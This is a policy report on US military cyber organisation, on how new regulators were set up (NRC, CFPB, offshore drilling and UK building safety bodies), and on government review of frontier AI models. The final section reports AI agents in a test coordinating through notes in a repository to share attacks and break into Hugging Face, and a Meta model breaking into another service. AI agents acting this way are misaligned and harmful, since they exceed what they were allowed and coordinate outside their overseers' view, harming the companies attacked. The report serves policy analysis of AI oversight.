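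Congress has tried to give the command more influence. Joshua Stiefel, a former House committee staff member, says that since 2017 its commander has had legal authority to oversee incentive pay and the length of assignments. But the law requires the commander to act "in coordination with" the service chiefs, and Stiefel says this clause has kept the commander from using the authority. Removing the clause would take power from the chiefs, who are legally responsible for organising and training their own people.

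### Two remedies

One proposed remedy, CYBERCOM 2.0, leaves cyber personnel in their services and gives the command more say over their careers. The other would move them into a new service, usually called the Cyber Force. The table sets out the main differences. The timetable for CYBERCOM 2.0 comes from The Record's *Don't call it Cyber Command 2.0*, and the plan for a new service comes from a commission's proposals, as summarised by the Congressional Research Service.

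| | CYBERCOM 2.0 | Separate Cyber Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | The existing services, with the command's help | The new service |
| Advanced training | A new centre run by Cyber Command | The new service |
| Promotion | The existing services | The new service |
| Operations | Cyber Command | Cyber Command |
| Timetable | Training centre minimally ready late in fiscal 2028 and complete in 2031; some other parts not until 2033 | First units ready 12 to 18 months after the start |
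| Money | $75 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Initial budget of $10 billion to $11 billion, much of it money the military already spends |
| New law | Not needed | Needed |

### The case for CYBERCOM 2.0

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved the plan in November 2025, after his predecessor approved an earlier version. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, wants operators to serve several tours in cyber jobs, specialise in fields such as satellites or industrial controls, and later teach. They would spend some tours in their own service's cyber units, so the Army and Navy would keep people who understand both computers and the rest of the service. A talent management office would place liaison officers in each service, and an innovation centre would develop new tools.

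Haugh and his predecessor at the command, General Paul Nakasone, made the best case for this approach in testimony to a National Academies committee. Haugh argued that it would produce more capability sooner, because the command can act under existing law while a new service would take years to establish. If a new service later proved necessary, it would need the same training and career paths, so the work would not be wasted. Nakasone had struggled to get the services to train to the standard he needed, and he welcomed the command's control of advanced training. He feared that a new service would bring a bureaucracy that slowed everyone down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*.

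The plan follows the model of Special Operations Command, which controls money for its own special equipment while the services supply its soldiers. The comparison is encouraging, but special forces soldiers who return to their service are usually recognisably good at its main work, while a brilliant network operator posted to a destroyer may not be.

Lonergan and Montgomery doubt that the plan will be quick or simple. They point out that its training, talent and innovation offices duplicate organisations that each service already has. The plan includes 97 tasks for 19 parts of the department, according to Department of War slides. They also object that the command still can't make a service treat cyber as a priority. The 2017 authority over pay and assignments is evidence for this objection.

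A new pay scheme, due to start on 1 October 2026, soon showed how hard it is to standardise one part of the system. It would replace the services' separate bonuses with common payments for skill in five jobs, but many soldiers learned that they would lose between $100 and $1,000 a month. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*, reported that the Pentagon responded by letting those covered by the new scheme receive the old or new payment, whichever was higher, until the end of September 2027. The scheme may still work. The Pentagon says that more than 21 per cent of the Cyber Mission Force earned higher qualifications in the months after it announced the change in June, though it won't publish a breakdown.

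### The case for a separate service

The main argument for a Cyber Force is that its chief would have no other job, whereas a Navy chief has to worry about submarines, aircraft carriers and missiles, and can't reasonably put cyber first. Supporters recall that the Army resisted an independent air force in the 1920s and 1930s, and that opponents of the Space Force later argued that the existing services could manage. Both services now exist, but that doesn't show the objections were wrong.

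In June 2026 a commission run by two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published a plan for such a service. It would have about 20,000 active-duty personnel, 3,500 to 5,000 members of a new Cyber National Guard and 6,000 civilians. All uniformed members would be commissioned officers or warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers. Experts could therefore keep being promoted without becoming managers.

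Edward Cardon, a retired general who co-chaired the commission, also argued that the Army normally gives commanders finished equipment, but cyber units may have to build their own tools quickly because AI is shortening the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. A dedicated service could hire and promote people for this work.

The commissioners assumed that a president had already ordered the creation of the service, and they planned how to carry out the order. Their plan is therefore poor evidence that the country needs the service. Their estimate of 12 to 18 months also isn't directly comparable with the Pentagon's dates, because the ready units would at first consist largely of people transferred from the present force, with the same training as before.

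Stiefel says that almost none of the $10 billion to $11 billion cost would be new money, because the budget request for fiscal 2027 already includes $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations and the services already pay the personnel. But a new service would also need recruiters, lawyers, a headquarters and staff to deal with Congress. The Congressional Research Service mentions estimates of up to $20 billion a year for running one, twice the commission's figure.

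Haugh raised the harder question of what the new service would be responsible for. The Space Force can use altitude as its boundary, but a cyber service has no equally clear line. The Pentagon has about 225,000 people in cyber jobs, broadly defined, and 15,000 networks, and a service responsible for all of them might spend most of its effort on maintenance. The commission avoided this by limiting its proposal mainly to attack and active defence, leaving the existing services to run and secure their own networks. That is sensible for a small force, but it leaves the unglamorous work Slayton described with organisations that have never valued it highly.

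Lonergan and Montgomery's 2024 study conceded that transfers to a separate cyber service would take time and might take essential staff from Cyber Command, according to Nextgov's *The US must create an independent cyber armed service, report argues* (2024). Army divisions and Navy fleets might also wait longer for help from a separate service than from their own specialists.

The Space Force, founded in December 2019, gives some idea of what to expect. According to a GAO study reported by Defense One (2026), in 2025 the service had filled 13,500 of the 18,000 positions it said it needed, and it was particularly short of cyber staff. GAO also found that it had no comprehensive workforce plan. Its first chief described being the service's only member for several weeks. The commission wrote its plan partly to avoid such a start, and the Space Force may have overstated its needs. Even so, a shortage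 of a quarter after almost six years counts against the idea that independence solves recruitment.

### Congress and the question of timing

Officials no longer present CYBERCOM 2.0 and a Cyber Force as rival remedies. Katherine Sutton, who directs cyber policy at the Pentagon, told Congress in January 2026 that CYBERCOM 2.0 was "agnostic to the organizational model" and would support either the present system or a Cyber Force. In April she repeated that its core principles would be indispensable under any structure (Sutton 2026, *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*). Lonergan and Montgomery agree, and want the plan to prepare the way for a new service.

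The remedies are compatible in content, since any cyber service would need good training and long careers, but they conflict over timing. Lonergan and Montgomery recall that nearly a decade ago the head of Cyber Command asked for time to finish building the teams before anyone changed the structure. Congress later gave the command control of about $2 billion, and its supporters asked for time to use that authority. Parts of CYBERCOM 2.0 run until 2033, so supporters could make the same request for another seven years.

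In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 against an amendment to create a Cyber Force under the Army. Nine Democrats and four Republicans supported it, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reports that the main argument against it was that senators should wait for the National Academies to finish the study Congress had requested comparing the options. The National Academies still list that study as in progress. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, also said that AI was changing how the military would handle cyber security.

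The committee's bill would instead order an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organisation and resources it needs. It would also create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, to end a dispute between two Pentagon offices over what counts as a cyber operation. The House committee had approved its own defence bill earlier that month, and both chambers still had to vote and agree on a common text.

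On present evidence, Congress could reasonably wait for the study, but not for all of CYBERCOM 2.0 to be carried out. It could set an earlier test, such as whether the share of operators at the highest skill level has risen by 2028 and whether the services are releasing people for second and third tours. It could also remove the coordination clause for a few critical jobs, which would show whether the command can manage careers when it has real authority and would cost far less than creating a new service.

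### China's Strategic Support Force

China first tried a separate organisation, the Strategic Support Force, created on 31 December 2015 to combine military units for space, cyber operations, electronic warfare and psychological operations. Different departments of the general staff had previously handled cyber espionage and electronic warfare. Combining the units was meant to help them share information and support the rest of the armed forces.

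In April 2024 China dissolved the force and replaced it with three smaller ones: an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, which runs military networks. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. The government gave little explanation. Outside analysts suspect that the force's space and cyber parts had never worked closely together, so its headquarters added a layer of command and little else.

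Opponents of an American Cyber Force can point out that China undid a large reorganisation after only eight years, while supporters can reply that the cyber units gained independence from the change. The supporters' reading fits the new structure better, because China split up fields it had combined and did not return its cyber units to the army. It also separated cyber operations from running networks, much as the American commission proposes. Neither reading shows how well the units perform, because China keeps that secret.

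### The Pentagon's AI offices

The Pentagon has moved its AI specialists around much faster than its cyber specialists. Its best-known early AI project, Maven, began in 2017 under the intelligence staff and used image recognition to sort drone video. In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under its chief information officer, to spread AI through the services. Congress then required the centre to report to the deputy defence secretary.

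In 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre with its data office and the Defense Digital Service, a small group of technologists on short appointments, to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. By then most of the Digital Service's staff had resigned.

Part of the cyber pattern has recurred with AI. A small central office began under an official who had other responsibilities, and it depended on the military services, which controlled most of the people. GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not formally defined its AI workforce, so it could not identify its members or the skills it lacked. The services have again been slow to offer careers in the field. The Army announced a specialism for AI officers only in December 2025, seven years after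 the first joint AI centre opened.

Cyber Command rose steadily and gained missions of its own, while the AI office was moved up a level and then back down. One reason may be that the AI office mostly buys and builds tools for others, which the armed forces regard as support. Another may be that nearly every unit can use AI, from logistics to intelligence, so a single command for it would make less sense than one for cyber operations. A central office can still set standards and test products for all these units, though repeated mergers make it hard to keep staff who know how to do this.

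The pattern may recur more fully with autonomous weapons. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary, the committee's bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Such a command would presumably borrow its specialists from the services, as Cyber Command does, and would have the same trouble keeping them unless Congress decided at the start who controls their training, pay and postings.

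## What it takes to create a new oversight body

To create a new oversight body, a government has to pass a law or issue an order defining its scope, appoint a leader, hire staff and write rules. The body then makes its first decisions, and someone soon challenges it in court. The table shows how long four bodies took to gain their main working powers after the founding act.

| Body | Founding act | Main powers in use | Time | First staff |
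|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Law signed 11 October 1974 | 19 January 1975 | 100 days | Almost all inherited |
| US offshore drilling safety bureau | Interior secretary's order, 19 May 2010 | 1 October 2011 | 16 months | Mostly inherited |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Law signed 21 July 2010 | 21 July 2011 for large banks, January 2012 for many other lenders | 12 to 18 months | Transferred bank examiners and outside recruits |
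| Britain's Building Safety Regulator (BSR) | Law passed 28 April 2022 | 1 October 2023 | 17 months | Few inherited, many borrowed |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was the fastest to set up because its staff already worked as a unit. The Atomic Energy Commission had kept its regulators under a separate director since 1961. About 1,970 of them moved to the NRC, and 6,320 other employees went to a new energy research agency. The Building Safety Regulator had almost no existing staff to take on, because local councils and private firms had done the work before.

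### Separating safety from promotion

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics in the 1960s called its safety rules too weak, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history. The legal scholar Eric Biber wrote in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with conflicting goals tends to neglect those that are hard to measure. The AEC's success at safety was harder to measure than the number of reactors it helped to build, because nobody could count the accidents its reviewers prevented.

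Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) five commissioners from both parties, a research office and a large research budget, as the NRC (2014) explains. The research office mattered because the laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had gone to the agency that promoted nuclear energy. The NRC also inherited the AEC's rules, licences and lawsuits. Opponents of the Vermont Yankee reactor had sued over a licence the AEC granted, and the Supreme Court did not decide the case until 1978, when it ruled for the NRC and held that courts could not demand more elaborate hearings than the law required.

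Nine weeks after the NRC opened, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up, because their cables ran close together. The NRC's *Annual Report 1975* lists it among the year's abnormal occurrences. The AEC had licensed the plant with this weakness, and the NRC did not issue detailed fire protection rules until 1980.

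In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) promotional outlook still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), more than four years after the NRC was split from it. The Kemeny commission considered the NRC's five commissioners poor managers and wanted a single administrator to replace them. President Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority. *Atomic Fission*, a history of the AEC's break-up (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), reports that the NRC survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

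A single mission also has a drawback, because a regulator responsible only for safety takes the blame for an accident but not for the electricity people go without when it delays a reactor. In 2024, fifty years after separating nuclear regulation from promotion, Congress restored a little of the goal of promotion by telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

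### Breaking up the offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service split into an office to collect the money, a bureau to handle leases, and another bureau to enforce safety and environmental rules.

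Salazar could split the service without Congress because an earlier secretary had created it by order in 1982. That saved time, but a later secretary could also undo the split by order.

During the change, a temporary agency did all the work except revenue collection, which moved elsewhere in October 2010. Its director, Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, took office on 21 June 2010. The next day a federal judge blocked the government's six-month halt to deepwater drilling, finding that officials had not justified such a broad ban. The Interior Department issued a revised ban in July. A new overseer may thus have to defend an emergency decision in court within days of its leader taking office.

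An internal review that September found that the Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. Almost half of the inspectors surveyed thought they had received too little training. Separating the inspectors from the officials who sold leases did not add staff or improve training. Congress later addressed the shortage more directly by allowing higher pay for some engineers and inspectors.

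The split also left inspectors' personal ties to the industry in place. Investigators had found that inspectors in a Louisiana office accepted football tickets and hunting trips from companies, and that one inspected a firm's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Bromwich dealt with these ties in August 2010 by requiring inspectors to stand aside from cases involving recent employers, relatives or close friends, which an undivided agency could also have done.

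GAO reported in 2016 that the safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster. Restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The split also meant that each bureau needed to know what the other had learned, because a company sent its exploration plan to the leasing bureau and its drilling permit application to the safety bureau.

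Christopher Carrigan found that agencies with several missions had lower performance ratings, but he doubts that the service's combination of missions explains the disaster. In a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, he argued that the service had largely followed the wishes of Congress, presidents and the public, who wanted more domestic oil. If he is right, a separate safety bureau is only a partial remedy, because it answers to the same politicians.

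### Pooling consumer protection

Before the 2008 financial crisis, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers. Most focused more on whether banks were financially sound, and a profitable bank that overcharged its customers looked sound. Lenders could also change regulators. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved in 2007 to an agency with a reputation for leniency.

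Congress moved most of these powers into the CFPB, but car dealers won an exemption, insurance stayed mostly outside, and the older agencies continued to examine banks with assets of $10 billion or less. The political scientist Terry Moe explained such compromises in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). An agency's supporters usually need some of its opponents' votes, so the opponents help to design it, and they have no reason to make it work well.

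Opponents also tried to block the appointment of a director. Without one, the bureau could supervise large banks but could not use its new powers over payday lenders and many other firms. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee until Congress weakened the bureau's structure. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 without the Senate's approval, claiming that the Senate was in recess. The Supreme Court later ruled that other appointments he had made that day were invalid. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray and he had reapproved his earlier decisions, which limited the ruling's effect on the bureau.

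A small Texas bank challenged the constitutionality of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in June 2012, a month before the bureau announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One. Lawsuits over the bureau's structure continued for more than a decade.

The CFPB still did work that its predecessors had neglected. By its own count, its enforcement had secured about $20 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers by 2024. The figure excludes what the rules cost borrowers or lenders, but it is good evidence that an agency with one mission will pursue it harder than seven agencies that treat it as secondary.

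### A regulator that started from nothing

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats with combustible cladding, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry found that construction firms could often choose who checked their work, which gave the checkers a commercial reason to be lenient, according to Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Parliament made the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) the only authority that could approve work on high-rise residential buildings in England, and placed it inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety agency.

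Developers of high-rise buildings now have to pass "gateway 2", a review of the design, before starting construction. The law allows the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one.

In September 2025, two officials told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the plan for the building regulator had contained hundreds of assumptions that nobody had been able to test (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). The regulator had expected better and fewer applications than it got, and partners with more time to spare. For each case it assembled a team from several organisations, usually including a building inspector and a fire specialist. Setting up a team took six weeks, half the time allowed for the whole decision on a new building.

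In early 2024 two private firms stopped checking buildings, and 50 of their projects passed to the BSR by law. Some were nearly finished, and the BSR received none of the firms' assessments. The regulator decided that summer to hire more people. Recruitment took six months, and new staff needed another three before their work affected decisions, so the decision to hire took most of a year to have any effect.

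Many applicants were also unprepared. About 40 per cent of applications failed a basic check for required documents. Some that passed had serious design faults, including some whose computer models showed smoke being pumped into fire exits. But the Lords committee also blamed the BSR for not clearly explaining what a good application looked like, much as power companies had blamed the NRC over digital controls.

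From August 2025, a new "innovation unit" brought more of the reviewers for new buildings in-house. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the median approval time fell in a year from 43 weeks to 22. The Building Safety Regulator has still not met its legal deadlines, and its total caseload grew between June and November 2026. The first column of figures comes from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) and the next two from its *Building control approval application data* (2026).

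| Type of work | Cases open, late June | Cases open, 1 November | Median time, latest 12 weeks | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 138 | 183 | 20 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Repairs to outside walls, such as replacing cladding | 342 | 292 | 32 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Work inside existing buildings | 952 | 1,116 | 30 weeks | 8 weeks |

Some of the growth came from developers who applied before a new levy took effect in October. A simple formula shows how far the regulator still has to go:

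open cases = applications per week × weeks per case

In the spring, about 43 applications for work inside buildings arrived each week. If each had taken eight weeks, about 344 (43 × 8) would have been open at any time, roughly a third of the actual number.

Approval rates have also risen, to 95 per cent for new buildings. That may reflect better applications, but approval rates do not measure whether the approved buildings are safer, and this one excludes applications that the regulator returned as invalid or that applicants withdrew. Between April and June, the regulator approved 33 of the 37 new-building applications it decided, or 89 per cent. If the 17 invalid or withdrawn applications are included, it approved 33 of 54, or 61 per cent.

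### Moving the regulator out of its host

On 27 January 2026 the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) left the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and became a separate public body under the housing ministry. This was a step towards the single construction regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. The law came into force that day, but staff and services were to move in stages. Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025) records that the regulator's chief inspector, Philip White, had warned of disruption. A Lords committee supported a single regulator but wanted further reorganisation to wait until the BSR met its deadlines. Ministers answered that a dedicated body would have clearer accountability and more focus.

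The evidence that independence sped up the Building Safety Regulator's (BSR) decisions is weak. In December 2025, while the BSR was still part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a minister told Parliament that its innovation unit had already cut decision times by 20 weeks or more. Officials attributed the delays to untested assumptions, scattered reviewers and poor applications, and the BSR could work on all three inside or outside the HSE.

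The move could not increase the number of specialists either. Only about 600 inspectors in the country were qualified for the most complex high-rise work. In June 2026, about three quarters of the people who had worked on applications came from outside organisations (493, compared with 152 BSR employees). If the BSR hires more inspectors permanently, councils may not have enough for lower buildings. A new AI body would face a similar problem because it would recruit from the same few specialists as existing regulators. Unlike the BSR, it would also have to compete with AI companies for them.

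The BSR also moved in the opposite direction from the American nuclear and offshore regulators, leaving an agency devoted to safety for a ministry with a target of 1.5 million new homes. The regulations preserve its operational independence, and slow approvals can also endanger people waiting for new cladding. But on the day of the move, the government announced work to make the regulator "more proportionate", according to UK Parliament's *Building Safety* (2026). Peers argued in 2026 that ministers who want a regulator to accept more risk must give it political cover, Local Government Lawyer reports. Otherwise the regulator will take the blame for the ministers' choice.

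### Which old failures a new body escapes

A new body can avoid a failure caused by its predecessor's priorities. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the clearest case, because the older agencies had the power to protect borrowers but made little use of it. Even then, the improvement depends on who staffs the new body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a new mission but inherited its predecessor's staff, and its outlook changed slowly.

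A new name and budget do little to fix a lack of knowledge. The offshore inspectors needed training, and the BSR needed people who could review a fire strategy. Founding a body can help indirectly if legislators are willing to pay for specialists at a new agency but not at an old one. However, it keeps managers busy with contracts, computer systems and transfers for a year or more. So if an existing agency has the right priorities and lacks only specialists, hiring them is usually the better first step.

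New bodies are also easy to abolish or weaken, because few people depend on them yet. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. A change in the party in power was an important cause. The count includes many minor agencies and some that merged into others, so it overstates the danger to a major safety regulator. It still suggests that an agency founded by one party is likely to face trouble when the other takes office.

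### The president's power to remove commissioners

Congress long tried to protect regulators from such changes by limiting the president's power to dismiss their leaders. These laws usually let the president remove a commissioner only "for cause", meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in the 1935 case Humphrey's Executor v. United States, and Congress copied it in dozens of agencies, including the NRC.

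The Court began to reverse course in 2010. In Seila Law, a 2020 case about the CFPB, it ruled that Congress could not protect a single director with so much power from being fired at will by the president. The bureau's Republican critics had wanted that result, but the first president to benefit was Biden, a Democrat, who forced out a Trump appointee in January 2021. Trump used the same power to dismiss Biden's appointee four years later.

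On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Court overruled Humphrey's Executor and held, six to three, that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the majority's examples of executive power as issuing binding rules, deciding cases inside the agency and suing in the government's name. Most regulators do at least one of these.

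The Supreme Court's ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but its reasoning also applies to similar commissions. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that President Trump had already removed Democratic members of the agencies that handle job discrimination and unsafe products. He had dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson a year before the decision.

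The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld the protection of the Fed's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A body founded now would have no such tradition. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because it was based on the administration's failure to let Governor Cook argue her case.

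The Court did not define the limits of executive power or decide whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appoints. The dissenting justices warned that the reasoning might also threaten the job protection of ordinary civil servants. Losing that protection would matter a great deal to an expert unit, whose members may have to tell their superiors that a favoured product is unsafe.

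### Money, fixed standards and divided power

Rachel Barkow argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that scholars paid too much attention to protecting agency leaders from removal and neglected other safeguards of an agency's independence, such as its funding and its ability to publish information that the public can use.

Congress gave the CFPB unusually secure funding by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal cap, without an annual vote. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget chief, requested no money from the Fed for the next quarter. In April the bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees, but a judge blocked the dismissals. The case was still in the courts at the end of the year. In July, Congress also cut the cap almost in half,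 from 12 per cent of the Fed's operating expenses to 6.5 per cent. Separate funding can protect an agency from a hostile committee in Congress, but it does little against a president who can choose a director unwilling to spend the money.

Standards are harder to evade when the law states what a product must achieve, because a new commissioner can't quietly lower the requirement and people harmed by a violation may be able to sue. The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. When the Environmental Protection Agency tried to allow pesticide residues that posed only a trivial risk, an appeals court ruled in 1992 that the law had no such exception. By then laboratories could detect far smaller traces than in 1958, so the clause was banning substances of little danger, and Congress exempted pesticides from it in 1996. A fixed standard for AI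 would become outdated much faster. Legislators could instead fix the procedure, for example by requiring an outside test and publication of the results before any approval, and leave the test itself to specialists.

Congress can also divide power within an agency. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do this, including a quorum (a minimum number of members who must be present) and a requirement that more than a bare majority agree. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority requirement would force the president's appointees to win over at least one member from the other party. The Senate could also keep a commission below its quorum by refusing to confirm new members.

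Quorum and voting rules can stop an agency from acting, and the effect on safety depends on what happens when it does nothing. A reactor can't operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a commission that couldn't act would approve no new reactors. Where companies may sell a product until a regulator orders a recall, a regulator that can't act leaves dangerous products on the market. These rules therefore suit a body that must give permission in advance much better than one that has to step in afterwards.

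Another way to divide the work is to place investigation outside the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board examines air accidents and publishes its findings, but it can't write aviation rules, so it can criticise the FAA without defending earlier approvals of its own. A body that only tests and reports might also have a stronger constitutional case for protecting its leaders from removal, since it would not enforce the law against anyone. The Supreme Court has not decided that question, and such a body would need another agency to act on its findings.

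## Who examines frontier AI models now

An airline can use a general-purpose AI model to search maintenance manuals, a hospital can use the same model to summarise patients' notes, and a criminal can use it to look for ways to hack either one. The FAA could examine the maintenance tool, and the FDA could examine a diagnostic product built on the model. Neither agency has much reason to test whether the model can write a working cyberattack or help someone grow a dangerous virus, because the model has those abilities whatever product it is used in.

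Most sector regulators also wait until a company has something to sell. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can do damage before then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in early May 2026, AI agents in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model had trouble with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. This led to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's service during a test, after a contractor's configuration mistake gave it internet access. Neither break-in involved customers, so a regulator that waits for a product would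 have had nothing to examine.

### The American process

The American arrangement follows a pattern that Anthropic set with its Claude Mythos model. The company found that Mythos could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It kept the model from the public and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers found them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, turns this kind of staged release into a government programme.

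Trump's executive order on AI allows the government up to 30 days with each model. An earlier draft would have allowed 90. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump called off the signing in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

The order gives the leading role to the NSA, and smaller ones to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, divides the work like this:

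| Step | Who does it | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting White House officials and NIST | No |
| Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | The NSA's director, consulting CISA and White House officials | No |
| Give the government access for up to 30 days | The developer | Yes |
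| Choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, for early access | The developer and the government together | Yes |
| Release the model to the partners, and later to everyone else | The developer | The developer decides |

The order also states that none of this authorises a licensing requirement. A developer may release a covered model without showing it to anyone.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company that declines the programme can still be given the label. That is true on paper, but such a company can probably avoid the label until it releases its model, because the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. By then the label has lost most of its purpose, which is to identify the models the government wants to see early.

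### What a hacking benchmark measures

The NSA's tests are secret, but a public evaluation gives an idea of what such tests can involve. In July 2026 the American and British testing centres examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after the model's release, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

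One test gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 never reached the worst outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's computer, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had completed it in six and seven.

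Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn scores like these into a yes or no. Suppose a model is covered if it takes over the network in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would still meet that threshold in about 37 per cent of ten-attempt tests. The label would depend partly on luck unless the testers ran many more attempts.

They also have to decide whether to assess a model with its safeguards on or off. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the centres tested the American models with safeguards off to measure their maximum capabilities, although the public versions have them on. A threshold based on tests without safeguards would cover more models than one based on tests with them, and outsiders don't know which kind of test the NSA uses.

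### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework, which sets out how companies take part, at the start of August. The order makes the benchmark and the threshold secret but doesn't require secrecy for the framework. Still, a White House official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House went over the framework with invited companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners are or whether they can include allied governments. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). By then federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, and the campaign group Protect Democracy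 was among the critics, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

Most of what is known comes from people who attended briefings. Nolan's sources say the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. Officials from several agencies will do the review, and companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. One advantage is that reviewers test roughly what customers will get, whereas the FAA worked from a description of MCAS that Boeing had stopped updating. But a review at that stage is too late to influence how the company trained the model or to catch an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which began during the company's own testing.

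The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. One of these is Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests. A Chinese company would be unlikely to offer the US government an early look anyway, but the exclusion also seems to cover American open-weight models. Some of their makers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

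The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways a voluntary scheme can miss dangerous models: a major developer may stay out, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short. Thirty days is probably enough for hacking tests alone, since the two centres produced a preliminary result on Kimi K3 in a week. It is less clear that the agencies can pay for the work. The order came with no new money, and the Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for the clearinghouse it must run to coordinate repairs of software flaws found with AI's help.

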